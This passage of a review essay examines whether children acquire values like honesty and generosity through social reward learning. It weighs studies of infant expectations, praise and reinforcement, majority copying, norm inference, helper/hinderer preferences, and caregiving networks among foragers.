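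In the 2026 study, infants whose mothers reported more symptoms of depression were also less surprised when the woman in the video ignored the crying baby. The researchers suggest that depressed mothers may respond less sensitively, so their infants come to expect less. They also suggest that these infants may find it harder to stay calm in a laboratory and so take in less of the video. Genes that affect both the mother's mood and the infant's temperament could also produce the association.

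The Austrian replication offers slight evidence against learning. Ciftci and colleagues asked 48 of the parents how often their infants shared cups or food with various people and how often the infants saw their parents do so. The answers had no detectable relationship with how long the infants looked at the woman with the orange. If infants had learned from experience that people who share food also comfort each other, those with more of this experience might have shown the effect more strongly. However, each infant saw the puppet cry only once, which gives a noisy measure of what that infant expects.

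Four months is also early to have learned that adults comfort crying babies, although infants that age have cried often enough to have had many chances to learn it. Thomas and colleagues leave open whether infants are born with some understanding of care or build it up from the care they get. They note that almost all the infants in this research were American, Canadian or European. In some places people share saliva well beyond the family, so infants there might draw a different conclusion from the shared orange.

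Another experiment tested whether infants predict how someone will behave towards them. Infants of about 12 months watched a video of their own parent imitating one of two puppets. Later, both puppets moved their mouths while a voice called the infant's name, and infants looked longer at the puppet their parent had imitated, as though it were the one calling. When the adult in the video was another infant's parent, infants looked at both puppets equally. They also showed no preference when the puppets seemed to be calling a different baby.

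Neither puppet had ever rewarded these infants. An infant who only tracked how each person had treated her, as Ben did in the worked example, would expect nothing from either puppet. These infants apparently used what they knew about their parent instead, whereas Cleo dealt with strangers by averaging over everyone. The infants' behavior suggests that a parent's relationships could affect whom a child pays attention to before anyone else has rewarded her.

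The four-year-old who wrestles with her brother and raises her hand for her teacher has learned how each of them responds to her actions. These experiments don't measure that kind of learning. To test it in infants, researchers would need to have two adults respond differently to the same action, such as banging a cup, and see whether the infant bangs it more for the adult who laughs.

### Reinforcing generosity

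Responses from others can change animals' behaviour. A male cowbird sings a song more often if a female answers it with a stroke of her wing, and in the 1960s researchers conditioned a chimpanzee's calls with social rewards. Hrdy and Burkart noted that marmosets' calls mature faster with reliable feedback. However, Ho and colleagues describe the cowbirds' courtship display as a narrow case, and a bird's song is not a value.

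Psychologists who applied conditioning to raising children relied on operant conditioning, in which the consequences of a behaviour make it more or less frequent. This theory predicts that children will become more generous if people reward generosity.

Praise and scolding can generally teach children whether to help others. A 1975 study by Gelfand, Hartmann and colleagues examined how prompts and praise affected children's donations, and Ho and colleagues count it among the successes. In 1978, Rushton and Teachman used praise or scolding to teach boys aged 8 to 11 whether to give money they had won to an anonymous child. Two weeks later, the boys were still doing what they had learned. Grusec and Redler found in 1980 that what children learned about helping others became more stable and more general between the ages of 5 and 10.

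Praise also affects everyday behaviour. A 2012 review of 41 studies found that responses such as praise and reprimands made children more likely to do what their parents told them. Four-year-olds were more helpful after explicit approval than after no response. In another study, preschool children whose mothers approved of helpful acts at home, such as clearing up the dishes, were more likely to be helpful at school. This last result comes closest to showing a value that carries over to people who never gave the praise. But it is a correlation, and it may arise because helpful children give their mothers more to approve of.

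Conditioning was less able to explain why the learning lasted. The boys in Rushton and Teachman's study had no obvious reason to keep giving money away after the praise stopped, unless they expected more praise.

The boys may have still expected approval, since two weeks is a short time and they were returning to the same sort of task with the same sort of adult. The title of Rushton and Teachman's paper also refers to "model induced altruism", so the boys had an example to follow as well as praise. Grusec and Redler's title pairs reinforcement with attribution, the idea that children's behaviour depends on what kind of person they think they are. A boy who decides that he is generous has a reason to give that doesn't depend on who is present.

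Psychologists moved on to observation, instruction and attribution after finding that these better explained behaviour once praise stops. They had not shown that praise doesn't work.

Kochanska and her colleagues studied children at home to see whether they kept their mothers' rules, such as tidying up or leaving certain toys alone, when their mothers were out of the room. Four- and five-year-olds often did, but two- and three-year-olds did so much less. Mothers whose children adopted the rules as their own tended to use mild and infrequent praise and blame. Children who needed constant reward and punishment to keep going didn't adopt the rules.

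This is some evidence against the simplest reading of the reward claim, on which more reward should produce a stronger habit. But a mother whose son ignores her rules has to keep praising and scolding him, so the constant feedback could be a result of his behaviour rather than its cause. Part of the finding also fits conditioning theory, because animals rewarded only some of the time generally persist longer once the reward stops. The update rule with a fixed learning rate doesn't produce this effect.

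Eisenberg and colleagues measured children's feelings as well as their conduct. They showed children films meant to arouse sympathy and asked mothers how they brought up their children. Daughters whose mothers said they used reinforcement to teach sympathy responded to the films with more sympathy. This finding is relevant to general values because such values involve emotion, which counts of donations don't measure. But the finding relies on mothers' reports, and a sympathetic mother may pass on sympathy in other ways.

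### Rewards that backfire

Reward can also make children less helpful. Warneken and Tomasello found that extrinsic rewards, which are unrelated to the activity itself, undermined altruism in 20-month-olds. The update rule can't easily explain this. Under the rule, if a toddler already helps because she likes helping, an added reward should raise the value of helping. When the reward stops, her helping should return to its original level, not fall below it.

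One common explanation is that a reward changes how a child understands helping. She used to help because the other person needed something, but now she helps to earn prizes, so she loses her reason to help when the prizes stop. Whatever the explanation, the finding suggests that toddlers have some wish to help before anyone rewards them for it, which supports the rival view that social motives are inborn. However, by 20 months a child has also had a good deal of time to learn.

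Material rewards don't always have this effect. Cooke and colleagues (2011) offered children a vegetable they disliked, and gave some of them stickers for eating it and others praise from the experimenter. One month and three months after the rewards stopped, both groups still ate more of the vegetable than children who had been offered it without a reward or not offered it at all.

Stickers don't always spoil a child's motivation, since the children who got them for the vegetable did not go back to refusing it. Ho and colleagues reconcile the two results by pointing out that these children didn't already want to do what they were rewarded for, while the children in the other case did. A reward can weaken an interest someone already has, but it can also get her to start doing something that doesn't interest her.

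Cooke's result gives the proposal only limited support, because praise may only have kept children eating the vegetable until they came to like its taste. After that, the taste itself would reward them. Telling the truth may sometimes become rewarding in a similar way, if it brings a feeling of relief or saves a child from having to remember what she said. But it has no taste she could come to like, and it can mean losing a favourite toy or an afternoon's play.

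Stickers and praise both had lasting effects, so the study gives no evidence that only the effects of social rewards can last. The comparison doesn't fully separate material from social rewards, though, because a sticker from an adult who has just watched a child swallow a piece of turnip also conveys approval, much as "well done" does.

The effect of rewarding the girl for owning up depends on her existing motives. If she already dislikes deceiving her grandmother, paying her for confessions could do harm. If she would otherwise hide the broken vase, praise might get her to start telling the truth. Most four-year-olds probably have some of both motives, and the reward claim doesn't predict which one a given reward will affect.

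### Praise as a message

Ho and colleagues favour interpreting praise as a message. They imagine a father who praises his daughter when she shares her toys and punishes her when she hoards them. From his message, she may conclude that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as lasting friendships, even though she can't yet see how. Or she may come to find sharing worthwhile in itself because her father does.

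Suppose the girl owns up and her grandmother is too distracted to respond. Under the update rule, the girl then expects less from owning up. If thanks are a message, she hasn't received one, so her expectation doesn't change. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner did something similar when its caregiver was away, but if thanks are a message, the girl's expectation would stay the same even with her grandmother silent in the same room.

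Children can sometimes learn from silence. If a teacher praises every child who tidies up except one, that child may well conclude that she did it badly. Ho and colleagues accept that the effect of a message alone eventually fades. If the daughter never finds out what sharing is good for, she will stop valuing it, unless she has come to enjoy it for its own sake.

The way people teach with rewards fits the idea that a reward is a message. Suppose a dog is five steps from a goal, and its owner gives it one treat for each step towards the goal and three more for reaching it, which ends the lesson. A dog that walks straight to the goal gets eight treats. A dog that keeps stepping forward and back gets one treat for every two steps, so after 18 steps it has nine treats and can still earn more. If the dog cares only about treats, pacing is the better plan.

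The owner could prevent this by taking away a treat for every step back, so that a round trip earns nothing, but people don't think of doing so. Ho and other colleagues asked participants to train a virtual dog to follow a path to a goal, and nearly all of them rewarded it for walking along the path as well as for arriving. Some of the dogs were programmed to maximise reward and went back along the path to collect more, but the participants kept rewarding them.

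A child who wanted only praise could exploit her parents in the same way. If her father says "well done" each time she puts a brick in the box, she could get more praise by tipping out the bricks and starting again. A three-year-old might do this as a joke, but she probably wouldn't think her father wanted it, because she understands that he was praising progress towards a tidy room.

The dog experiment is good evidence that people give praise as if the learner will understand its purpose, but it doesn't test whether children do understand it. It also damages the reward claim less than it first appears to. Knox and Stone found that people can successfully train a machine with rewards of this kind if it tries to maximize only the next reward. The one-step update rule describes such a learner. If a step forward earns 1 and a step back earns 0, it goes forward, though extinction is still a problem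 for it.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested how people interpret praise and blame, and they rely mainly on studies of imitation. In one, 18-month-olds watched an adult try to do something and fail, and then did what the adult had been trying to do. Chimpanzees in a similar study mostly reproduced the results of what they saw rather than the actions. In other studies, children copied an adult more closely if she had first made eye contact or said their name, which suggests they thought she was teaching them. A toddler who can work out what an adult is trying to do can probably also work out what she is pleased about, but nobody has shown that toddlers do this whenever an adult smiles.

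A second argument is that few animals seem to train their young with anything like praise. Many animals learn well from rewards, so if praise were just another reward, we might expect more of them to use it. Meerkats give their pups dead or disabled scorpions to practise on, but they don't reward them for handling the scorpions well. Macaque mothers sometimes pucker their lips to encourage an infant to walk towards them, but infants walked significantly more after this encouragement in only one of the 12 weeks observed.

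The proposed explanation is that this kind of teaching isn't worth the effort unless the pupil can understand what the teacher means. Ho and colleagues acknowledge an alternative, which is that researchers may find animals' approval hard to recognise. The comparison is also weak evidence about a child's first year or two, when her ability to read other people's intentions is still developing.

### What remains of the reward claim

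The theory still includes reward learning. A child who treats praise as a message has expectations about which actions are worthwhile, and she tends to choose the best of them. The theory adds a step in which she infers what the praise means. Praise then adjusts her expectations directly or changes what she finds rewarding, and she doesn't have to be seeking more praise in either case. The theory therefore drops the idea that children are good because they want approval.

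This version explains how a child could keep owning up after her grandmother stops thanking her, which the update rule couldn't. It also lets her learn more from each response. Ho and colleagues imagine a toddler whose mother scolds him for climbing onto a chair beside the kitchen counter, where there is a shiny object that she knows is a knife. If he asks himself why she is cross, he can work out that she doesn't want him climbing on the counter or playing with the shiny object either, even though she has never scolded him for those. Similarly, a child who asks why people are pleased when she shares her toys may see that lending a pencil is the same sort of act.

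But the more children learn by inferring what other people care about, the less the number of rewards can explain what they learn. A child who misjudges what her father cares about could learn the wrong lesson from a month of thank-yous.

An experiment could try to separate the pleasure of praise from its content. Suppose an adult warmly praises a child for sharing, but has obviously mistaken her for someone else or was looking the other way when she shared. The child could enjoy the praise without learning anything about sharing from it. If she shares more afterwards, that would suggest the pleasure of being praised caused the change. If praise has an effect only when the adult saw what she did, its content probably matters more. A child might enjoy praise less when she knows she hasn't earned it, so the experimenter would have to check that it still pleased her.

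Children probably learn from other people's responses both as rewards and as deliberate teaching. Ho and colleagues give the example of a boy whose friends can't help laughing when he passes wind. They aren't trying to teach him anything, so he should treat their laughter as an ordinary reward. Similarly, when the girl's brother laughs as they wrestle, he is having fun, and she learns that wrestling with him is fun. But when her teacher thanks her for owning up, the teacher means to tell her something about honesty. If children treat the two kinds of response differently, the girl may wrestle only with her brother partly because nobody presented wrestling as the right thing to do, and not only because her grandmother and her teacher disliked it.

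## Experiments on how children generalise from what several people do

In the following experiments, researchers varied how many people a child saw doing something, or how many agreed with one another, and then looked at whom the child copied or believed. None of the experiments directly tests the breadth claim. A direct test would vary how many people reward a child while keeping the total reward the same.

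### Three people once or one person three times

*Majority-Biased Transmission in Chimpanzees and Human Children, but Not Orangutans* (Haun, Rekers and Tomasello, 2012) reports the nearest thing to a direct test. It used a box with three coloured sections, each with a hole, that released a chocolate drop when a ball was dropped into a hole. Sixteen two-year-olds watched four children they knew use the box. One child dropped three balls into the same section. The other three all dropped one ball each into a second section, and nobody used the third. Each two-year-old then got three balls.

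Each of the two sections in use had paid out three chocolates, so a child who only counted the rewards she saw should have had no preference. Chimpanzees and orangutans took the same test with peanuts as rewards. The table shows which sections they put their balls in.

| Percentage of balls | Section that three individuals used once each | Section that one individual used three times | Section that nobody used |
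|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 56 | 33 | 10 |
| Chimpanzees | 72 | 0 | 28 |
| Orangutans | 36 | 33 | 31 |

In a second study, 14 other two-year-olds watched one child use a section three times and another child use a different section once, so the number of people was equal but the number of rewards differed. The children put 55 per cent of their balls into the section used three times and 31 per cent into the section used once. The chimpanzees and orangutans showed no clear preference.

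Two-year-olds therefore paid attention to both the number of people and the number of rewards. We can roughly estimate how much each mattered by leaving out the balls that went into the unused section and comparing the rest with two simple strategies. A child who copied one of the four children at random would put 75 per cent of her balls into the majority's section in the first study and 50 per cent into the more rewarded section in the second. For a child who copied one of the actions at random, the figures would be 50 and 75 per cent. The real figures were 63 and 64 per cent, about halfway between the two strategies.

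This is the best evidence for the breadth claim among these experiments, but it isn't strong. Only nine of the 16 children in the first study mostly followed the majority. The statistical test also treated a child's three balls as independent choices, although a child whose first ball had produced a chocolate had good reason to use the same hole again. Chimpanzees followed the majority more consistently than children did, so copying what several individuals do can't be enough to produce values like honesty.

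A defender of reward learning can reply that children learn from seeing other people rewarded, as in the study of visual cues that Rigoli and Lennon described. Seeing three children succeed shows that the box works for more than one child, which seeing one child succeed three times doesn't. This could be tested, since the majority should lose its advantage once a child knows that the box works the same way for everyone. But because the chocolate came from a machine, the reply would show that a child can use several people to find out how something works, and would leave open whether those people's praise has the same effect.

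### Agreement about names

In *Going With the Flow*, Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009) showed children aged three and four a film of four women sitting in front of three unfamiliar objects. When a voice asked for "the modi", three women pointed to the same object and the fourth pointed to another. On average, the children agreed with the three women on about 2.7 trials out of four, compared with the 1.3 expected from guessing.

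Two of the women who had agreed then left. The one who stayed and the dissenter gave different names to new objects, and the children had to decide whom to ask and whom to believe. On average, they favoured the woman from the majority on about seven of the 11 questions. They had no other reason to trust her, since nobody had told them which answers were right.

In a second experiment, Corriveau and colleagues tested whether the children had chosen the object with three hands pointing to it only because they looked at it longer. Two women pointed with one hand each, while the dissenter pointed with both of hers. The children still sided with the two women and still trusted them afterwards, so they were responding to the number of people rather than the number of gestures.

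Inference easily explains this result. Suppose, for illustration, that each woman picks the right object 70 per cent of the time and each of the two wrong ones 15 per cent of the time. If three women independently choose one object and a fourth chooses another, the majority's object is about 22 times as likely to be the modi (0.7³ × 0.15 divided by 0.15³ × 0.7). If one woman points repeatedly to one object and another points once to a different one, the odds are even, because the repetition adds no evidence. A child who reasoned like this would take account of the number of people without being rewarded for it.

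The reward theorist's best reply is that a child who uses the words most people use gets what she asks for. After a few thousand conversations, she could have learned that siding with the majority is rewarded. This is plausible, and it predicts that children with less experience of talking should care less about agreement. Four-year-olds followed the majority more than three-year-olds in the second experiment, but the two ages did not differ in the first. Even if the reply is correct, reward explains only why she listens to majorities. Her beliefs then depend on what the majority says, and she may never have been rewarded for saying it herself.

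An earlier study by Fusaro and Harris, which Corriveau and colleagues describe, provides better evidence for the role of reward. Two bystanders smiled and nodded when one person named an object, and frowned and shook their heads when another person gave it a different name. Four-year-olds preferred the approved names, and some still trusted the approved speaker after the bystanders had left. So approval can affect what a child believes even when it is given to someone else. There were always two bystanders, though, so we can't tell from this study whether one would have had the same effect.

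Children may also go along with a group because they want to fit in. Haun and Tomasello found in 2011 that preschool children conformed less when they gave their answers in private, as we would expect if some of their agreement was an attempt to avoid standing out. Agreement of that kind would not persist without an audience.

Children take account of who agrees as well as how many people do. Faculti's summary page *children lose trust in a consensus composed of outgroup members* describes two studies of 136 European American and Taiwanese children aged four to seven. The children generally preferred to learn from people who agreed with one another but, as the title indicates, trusted them less if they came from an outgroup. Similarly, Byrnes expected approval to count for more when it comes from people the child likes or admires.

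In the experiments with unfamiliar objects, the children had to learn names. Agreement is unusually good evidence about names, because an object that everyone calls a modi is a modi. By contrast, a child whose whole family tells small lies to visitors can conclude that lying to visitors is normal there, but she might still think it wrong.

### A norm from one stranger

Three-year-olds sometimes infer a general rule from much less than a majority. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with 96 German children. The second was designed so that nothing would suggest a rule. An experimenter found some rubbish on the child's chair and put it in a bin bag. Later, a woman the child had never met, who had been writing at the next table, looked through the bag and laughed at what she found. In one of the four tasks,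 she took out a branch with a hooked end, held it level and used it to pull a piece of bark towards her. The child then had a turn with the objects.

A puppet that had been asleep woke up and moved the bark with the branch held upright, which worked just as well. Many children objected. An objection counted if it treated the woman's way as the standard, whether the child said the puppet "should not" do it like that, told it to use the branch differently, showed it how, or reported it to an adult.

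Some children saw the woman do this on purpose, and others saw her do it by accident and say "Oops!" In a third version, an adult who was already working with the child looked at her, said "Look!" and did the same thing. In the first experiment, the adult took the objects from her own bag, and some of them were proper tools.

| Average objections in four tasks | Adult showed the child | Stranger did it on purpose | Stranger did it by accident |
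|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from the adult's bag | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Rubbish | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Children who saw the stranger handle rubbish on purpose objected about four times as often as those who saw the accident, and almost as often as those an adult had shown what to do. But they objected in only about one task in five. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some children were too shy to speak up, though others may not have seen any rule. Some children may also have objected just because they liked the woman's way better. Schmidt and colleagues expect children to infer norms mainly from actions that have no obvious purpose, so that doing them in a particular way seems to be the point.

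No one had rewarded the child for pulling bark with a level branch, and she had seen one person do it once. A reward theorist could say that she objected because adults approve of children who correct others. This is less likely because the adult in charge had turned away to write something down, although the adult was still in the room. The abstract of *Young children enforce social norms* argues more generally that selfish motives don't easily explain why preschoolers correct other people, and that children do it because they increasingly identify with their group.

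Three-year-olds have probably been rewarded many times for doing things the way adults do them. Adults are pleased when a child holds a spoon properly, but they don't want her to copy them when they drop one. She could have learned from this to follow deliberate actions and ignore accidents. This fits Schmidt's observation in later work that children under three don't seem to infer norms as readily and may need to hear the rule in words. However, younger children might also need time to mature, whatever rewards they get.

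This reply is testable only if its defender says which children have had less of this kind of reward and predicts that they will object less. If he says only that every child must have had enough of it, no result could count against the reply. The testable version would also change the theory considerably, because reward would explain why children look for norms, but children could learn the norms themselves from anyone they happen to watch.

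The result is also a problem for the breadth claim. In the worked example with Ana, Ben and Cleo, having several partners helps only if people differ. A child who assumes that everybody follows the same rules can learn as much from one person as from ten. Schmidt and colleagues think that, in their first three years, children seem to notice only what particular people, such as their parents, expect of them. According to the sorting claim, children also learn about particular people first. But if a three-year-old then starts to assume that rules apply to everyone, she doesn't need to find out which of her partners agree.

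Paulus and Schmidt, in *The early development of the normative mind*, cite research in which three-year-olds applied the rules of a game only in the right context. A rule can therefore apply to everyone but only within one activity, much as Tomasello thinks roles do. A child who corrects every stranger who plays a game wrongly hasn't acquired a general value. Because the proposal counts partners, it tends to conflate generality across people with generality across activities.

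### Rules that an adult can't cancel

Vaish and Tomasello's *The Early Ontogeny of Human Cooperation and Morality* describes research by Turiel, Judith Smetana and others in which children aged three to six judged a boy who hit another child differently from a boy who wore a dress to nursery. The children might think a boy in a dress looked silly, but they accepted that he could wear one if an adult allowed it or if he came from a culture where boys did. They thought it would be wrong to hit an innocent child even with an adult's permission, and in other cultures too. In many places, nearly everyone a boy knows would disapprove of both actions, so if children sorted rules by how many people uphold them, they should have treated the two alike.

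If a teacher allows a boy to wear a dress and to hit someone, he can expect no punishment from her for either, so a child whose judgements depended on what adults reward should accept both. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children under about eight did judge by respect for authority. That would fit a reward theory much better than the later findings do.

But a teacher isn't the only person who responds. When a boy hits another child, the victim cries or hits him back, whatever the teacher has said, while seeing a dress doesn't make anyone cry. If we count the victim as a social partner, hitting has a history of bad responses that a teacher's permission can't erase. This is probably the strongest reply a reward theorist can make to any of these findings, and it relies only on responses that children actually get.

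It also predicts that children will care less about harm when the victim doesn't react. But Vaish and Tomasello report that children of 18 months to two years are concerned about someone who has been harmed even if she shows no distress. Young children also show less concern for a "crybaby", who gets very upset over something trivial, than for a person who is just as upset after a serious harm. They evidently respond to what happened to the person as well as to the crying.

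The reply can still hold if children have learned which events usually upset people. A toddler who has often seen people cry over broken toys could expect tears even when nobody cries. This would explain why she expects someone to be upset, but not why she minds when someone else breaks a stranger's toy and she loses nothing. Explaining that requires sympathy, which the proposal could treat as inborn, as it already does a liking for smiles.

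In Vaish and Tomasello's account of human evolution, norms became moral if they covered situations in which people already felt sympathy or a sense of obligation, and the rest became conventions. Learning from many partners doesn't by itself distinguish kindness from table manners, but sympathy would. The number of partners might still affect how widely a child applies a rule, but it wouldn't make the rule moral. Sympathy explains honesty less well than it explains the rule against hitting, because a lie that nobody discovers doesn't upset anyone. A child could know that everyone wants her to own up and still regard it as something grown-ups insist on, like washing her hands.

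Children can also judge what is right without acting on it. Vaish and Tomasello describe three- and four-year-olds who said that they and other children ought to share equally, and who refused to accept less than someone else. Only at seven or eight did children refuse to accept more. The four-year-olds knew the norm and applied it when they were given less, but not yet when they were given more, so the ability to tell right from wrong is weak evidence that a child has internalised a norm.

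### Helpers and hinderers

If infants prefer kind people before anyone has had much chance to teach them to, that supports the inborn account. In the best-known experiments, one puppet helps another reach a goal and a third gets in its way. Hamlin and Wynn showed infants a puppet that dropped its ball. A helper gave the ball back, and a hinderer took it away. Five-month-olds later reached for the helper more often, and three-month-olds looked at it more. In another version, a character struggles up a hill, and others push it up or down.

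ManyBabies, a collaboration between infant laboratories, repeated the hill version in a much larger study, with hundreds of infants across dozens of laboratories. The study's report, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* by Lucca and colleagues, describes the result as evidence against a preference for helpers in this version. The preference either is weaker than researchers had estimated, appears later, or does not exist.

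Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, defend the broader finding. They cite a meta-analysis that finds a preference for helpers even with the failed replications included, and they note that the ball version tends to produce a larger effect than the version in which a puppet tries to open a box. In their own first experiment, 11-month-olds watched the ball version over the internet and looked more at the helper. Small studies that find nothing are less likely to get published, so a meta-analysis can overstate an effect. For the hill version, the coordinated replication therefore deserves more weight. It is still unclear whether the ball version's effect would hold up in a test that large.

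A reward theorist can explain the preference even if it is real. By three months, people have fed, lifted and comforted an infant hundreds of times, so she could have learned to like people who help her and generalised this to people she only sees helping others. Researchers could test this by comparing infants whose carers respond quickly with infants whose carers don't. Unless the theory predicts a difference between these groups, studies of the preference can't support it, because a reward theorist could explain a preference by what infants have already learned and the absence of one by saying that they haven't learned enough.

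Woo and colleagues' later experiments are more informative about how infants keep track of people. Family members are sometimes kind and sometimes not, so a child who learns from them has to cope with exceptions. In these experiments, a puppet helped four times and hindered once, or the reverse. If infants kept a running average, they should have preferred the puppet that was kinder overall. When the exception came last, one planned analysis found this preference but others didn't. When it came first, infants showed no sign of a preference.

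The update rule predicts the opposite, because a fixed learning rate gives recent events more weight than earlier ones. An odd act at the start should therefore have less effect than one at the end. Woo and colleagues suggest that the infants may not have noticed the odd act when it came last, since they didn't look longer after it. The infants were watching puppets and not getting rewards themselves, so the rule might still describe how they learn from their own carers. But the experiments don't support the idea that 11-month-olds average over people's behaviour. Slightly older infants may do so, because 15- to 18-month-olds in an earlier study reached for the puppet that was kinder on the whole.

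Infants may also interpret help as a sign of a relationship. In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (Pepe, Woo and colleagues, 2026), infants aged 14 and 15 months saw one character help another push a boulder up a hill, and a third push it back down. A wall then blocked the character who had been helped. Infants looked for 20.9 seconds on average if the hinderer moved the wall and 17.2 seconds if the helper did, which suggests that they expected the helper to help again. When the wall blocked a new character instead, they looked equally long whichever of the two moved it.

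The infants seem to have thought that the helper cared about the particular character it had helped, because if they had decided it was kind, they should have expected it to help the newcomer too. In a further experiment, a helper assisted three characters equally often, but when it had to choose between them, it picked the second over the first and the third over the second. From the whole series of experiments, Pepe and colleagues conclude that infants also work out how much a helper cares about different partners. The question is still open, because Woo and colleagues point to other studies in which infants did expect someone to treat a new person as she had treated the last one.

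These findings fit the proposal's claim that infants learn about people one at a time, but they do less to explain how infants then develop general values. An infant who likes a helper because of its bond with someone may not be evaluating kindness, so even a reliable preference for helpers would be weak evidence for an inborn moral sense.

Children's own helping shows more clearly what reward does at this age. Vaish and Tomasello describe a 2017 study by Dahl and colleagues in which praise and encouragement increased helping at about 13 or 14 months, when it first appears, but had no effect a few months later. In other studies, two-year-olds helped even when the person who needed help was away and couldn't thank them. Their bodily arousal suggested that they wanted the person to be helped, whether or not they did the helping.

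A reward theorist can argue that praise starts the habit of helping, which then continues without praise. If so, toddlers who got little encouragement at 13 months should help less at two. But if toddlers whom nobody encourages start helping at the usual age, praise only speeds up a habit that would have developed anyway.

### People and positions

Children do treat particular people differently, as the sorting claim predicts. In Corriveau and Harris (2009), *Choosing your informant*, 61 children aged three to five heard two teachers give conflicting names and uses for new objects. They trusted the familiar teacher more than the unfamiliar one. Past rewards could explain this, since a familiar teacher has had far more chances to be nice to them. But preschoolers drop this preference if the familiar person turns out to be less accurate, so pleasant experience doesn't outweigh evidence of mistakes.

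Gratitude shows a similar mixture. Toddlers under two are more likely to help somebody who has helped them, which looks like simple learning from reward. By three, according to Vaish and Tomasello, children do more in return for someone who meant to benefit them than for someone who gave them the same benefit by accident. A reward theorist can reply that a person who means well is more likely to be useful again, so a child who wants future benefits has reason to care about intentions. With this reply the theory can explain the result, provided that the child can work out what people intend. The theory then depends on the same ability as the account of praise as a message.

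A role, unlike a personal history, applies to people the child has never met. In *Children's beliefs about parents drive their learning about the world*, Carrillo, Jara-Ettinger and Leonard (2025) told children aged five to eight about a child who found an unknown object. Either the child's parent or a friend then ran up and took it away. In the original study and a replication, with 136 children altogether, participants were more likely to think the object was bad if the parent had taken it. They apparently assumed that parents take things away to protect their children, and that friends have other reasons.

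Experience could have taught them this. Many children have had a parent take away scissors and a friend grab a toy. But the parent in the story was somebody else's, so the children had to either generalise from their own parents or learn from stories and conversation what parents are supposed to do. *Evaluating and Approaching a Strange Animal* raises the same two possibilities for why a child might trust a mother about whether an animal is safe. Children also don't assume that adults always know best. In *Who Knows Best*, VanderBorght and Jaswal (2009) asked 65 children aged three to five whether an adult or a child would be better at answering questions about healthy food and about toys, and the children sometimes preferred to ask a child.

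Cleo's rewards gave her no way to decide whether an elderly stranger belonged with her grandparent. Children can often work out from language which people belong together. Shutts and Kalish (2021), in *Intuitive sociology*, describe research in which calling someone "a Wayshan" led children to expect that other people who looked like her would share her characteristics. A teacher who says "First the girls line up, then the boys" suggests that the difference matters in other situations too, even though she hasn't said what girls or boys are like. Children also notice what people do together. Five- and six-year-olds thought that people building a house were more of a group than people waiting for trams.

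Reward theorists can accept all of this by saying that children learn from words whom to group together and from rewards how to behave with each group. They could test the idea by labelling the same set of rewarding adults as one group or two and seeing whether children's behaviour follows the labels. But they would have to concede that other people's words, rather than the pattern of reward, determine the boundaries between roles.

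What children know about a social position sometimes conflicts with their own experience of people in it. Shutts and Kalish report that toddlers and preschoolers think knowing about medicine matters more to being a doctor than handing out lollipops, although they may have encountered the two equally often and the lollipop may be one of the best parts of the visit. They also mention that a child can learn "stranger danger" even when every stranger she has met has been friendly to her.

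One could fairly answer that the reward claim is about what a child does, not how she defines a doctor. She may know exactly what doctors are for and still behave well because she wants the lollipop. But defending the reward claim this way means giving up part of the sorting claim, since a role includes an idea of what the position requires, and that idea doesn't seem to come from reward.

These experiments on positions also test what children think about other people's roles, while the proposal is mainly about children's own roles. The girl who raises her hand for her teacher might be following a rule for pupils, or she might have a habit specific to that teacher. The simplest test would be to bring in a substitute teacher who hasn't yet praised or ignored anyone and see whether the girl raises her hand when she wants to speak. It would also help to see whether she does so when her usual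 teacher visits her at home.

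## Comparisons of childhoods with few and many carers

In a forager camp, eight people may regularly pick up the same baby, while a baby in a city flat may have only her parents. If learning from more partners produces broader values, the baby in the camp should grow up to apply standards such as fairness to a wider range of people. Anthropologists have recorded in detail who held or comforted a child, but seldom what the child later came to value.

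### Counting carers

The best-known count comes from Courtney Meehan's research among Aka foragers in the Central African Republic. Hrdy and Burkart cite her average of six attachment figures per infant.

Psychologists usually study attachment with a laboratory test in which a parent leaves an infant and then returns. In the thesis *Multiple caretaking and attachment among the Aka foragers*, supervised by Meehan, Hawks (2011) instead timed how infants sought out people during an ordinary day. The infants turned to their mothers most, but other carers answered their cries just as promptly. Infants whose other carers responded more sensitively were less likely to be distressed when their mothers were away. This result concerns how sensitively carers responded, not how many there were, and easy-going babies may also be easier to respond to well.

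In *Sensitive responsiveness and multiple caregiving networks among Mbendjele BaYaka hunter-gatherers*, Chaudhary, Salali and Swanepoel (2024) followed 18 children under five in the Republic of Congo for 12 hours each. People other than the mother provided 40 to 50 per cent of the care. Simply Psychology's summary of the study gives an average of seven or eight such carers per child. But the most involved of them typically provided more than half of the non-maternal care, and the top four provided over 90 per cent.

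A simple count of carers therefore exaggerates how much variety a child gets. The formula in the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo assumed that rewards came evenly from J people. When they don't, J becomes 1 divided by the sum of each person's squared share. Suppose a mother gives 55 per cent of the care, and seven others divide the rest in the proportions 50, 25, 10, 6, 3, 3 and 3. The child then learns about as much about people in general as they would from 2.7 equally involved carers, compared with 2 for a child whose two parents share the work equally. A child who gave each person equal weight, however rarely they met, could learn more from the minor carers. Even so, Chaudhary and colleagues suspect that Mbendjele children may form about as many attachments as Western children.

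These carers also responded to crying in very similar ways. Someone answered 99 per cent of crying bouts, usually within 25 seconds, and nobody ever scolded a child for crying. A baby could therefore learn what happens when she cries almost as well from one carer as from eight.

Other methods measure slightly different things. In *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks*, Chaudhary and colleagues used portable remote-sensing devices to study who spent time near Agta and BaYaka children. These devices can show that an aunt sat beside a child, but not whether she responded when the child babbled. In *Comparing Attachment Networks During Middle Childhood in Two Contrasting Cultural Contexts*, researchers asked children about their own networks. Nseh children in Cameroon described larger networks than children in the German town of Bad Nauheim, though children in both places named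 a variety of people.

Societies can also differ less than their reputations suggest. Anthropologists have often described southern African foragers such as the !Xun as centring care on mothers, and central African foragers such as the Baka as sharing it widely. Tanaka, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Mother–Child Closeness and Cooperative Caregiving*, used the same method for both, recording whether anyone held the child in each 30-second interval. Mothers held children in 16 per cent of intervals among the !Xun and 17 per cent among the Baka. Other people held them in 9 and 15 per cent respectively. The data cover only 40 children in one village of each people, and the !Xun observations date from 2004 and the Baka ones from 2023.

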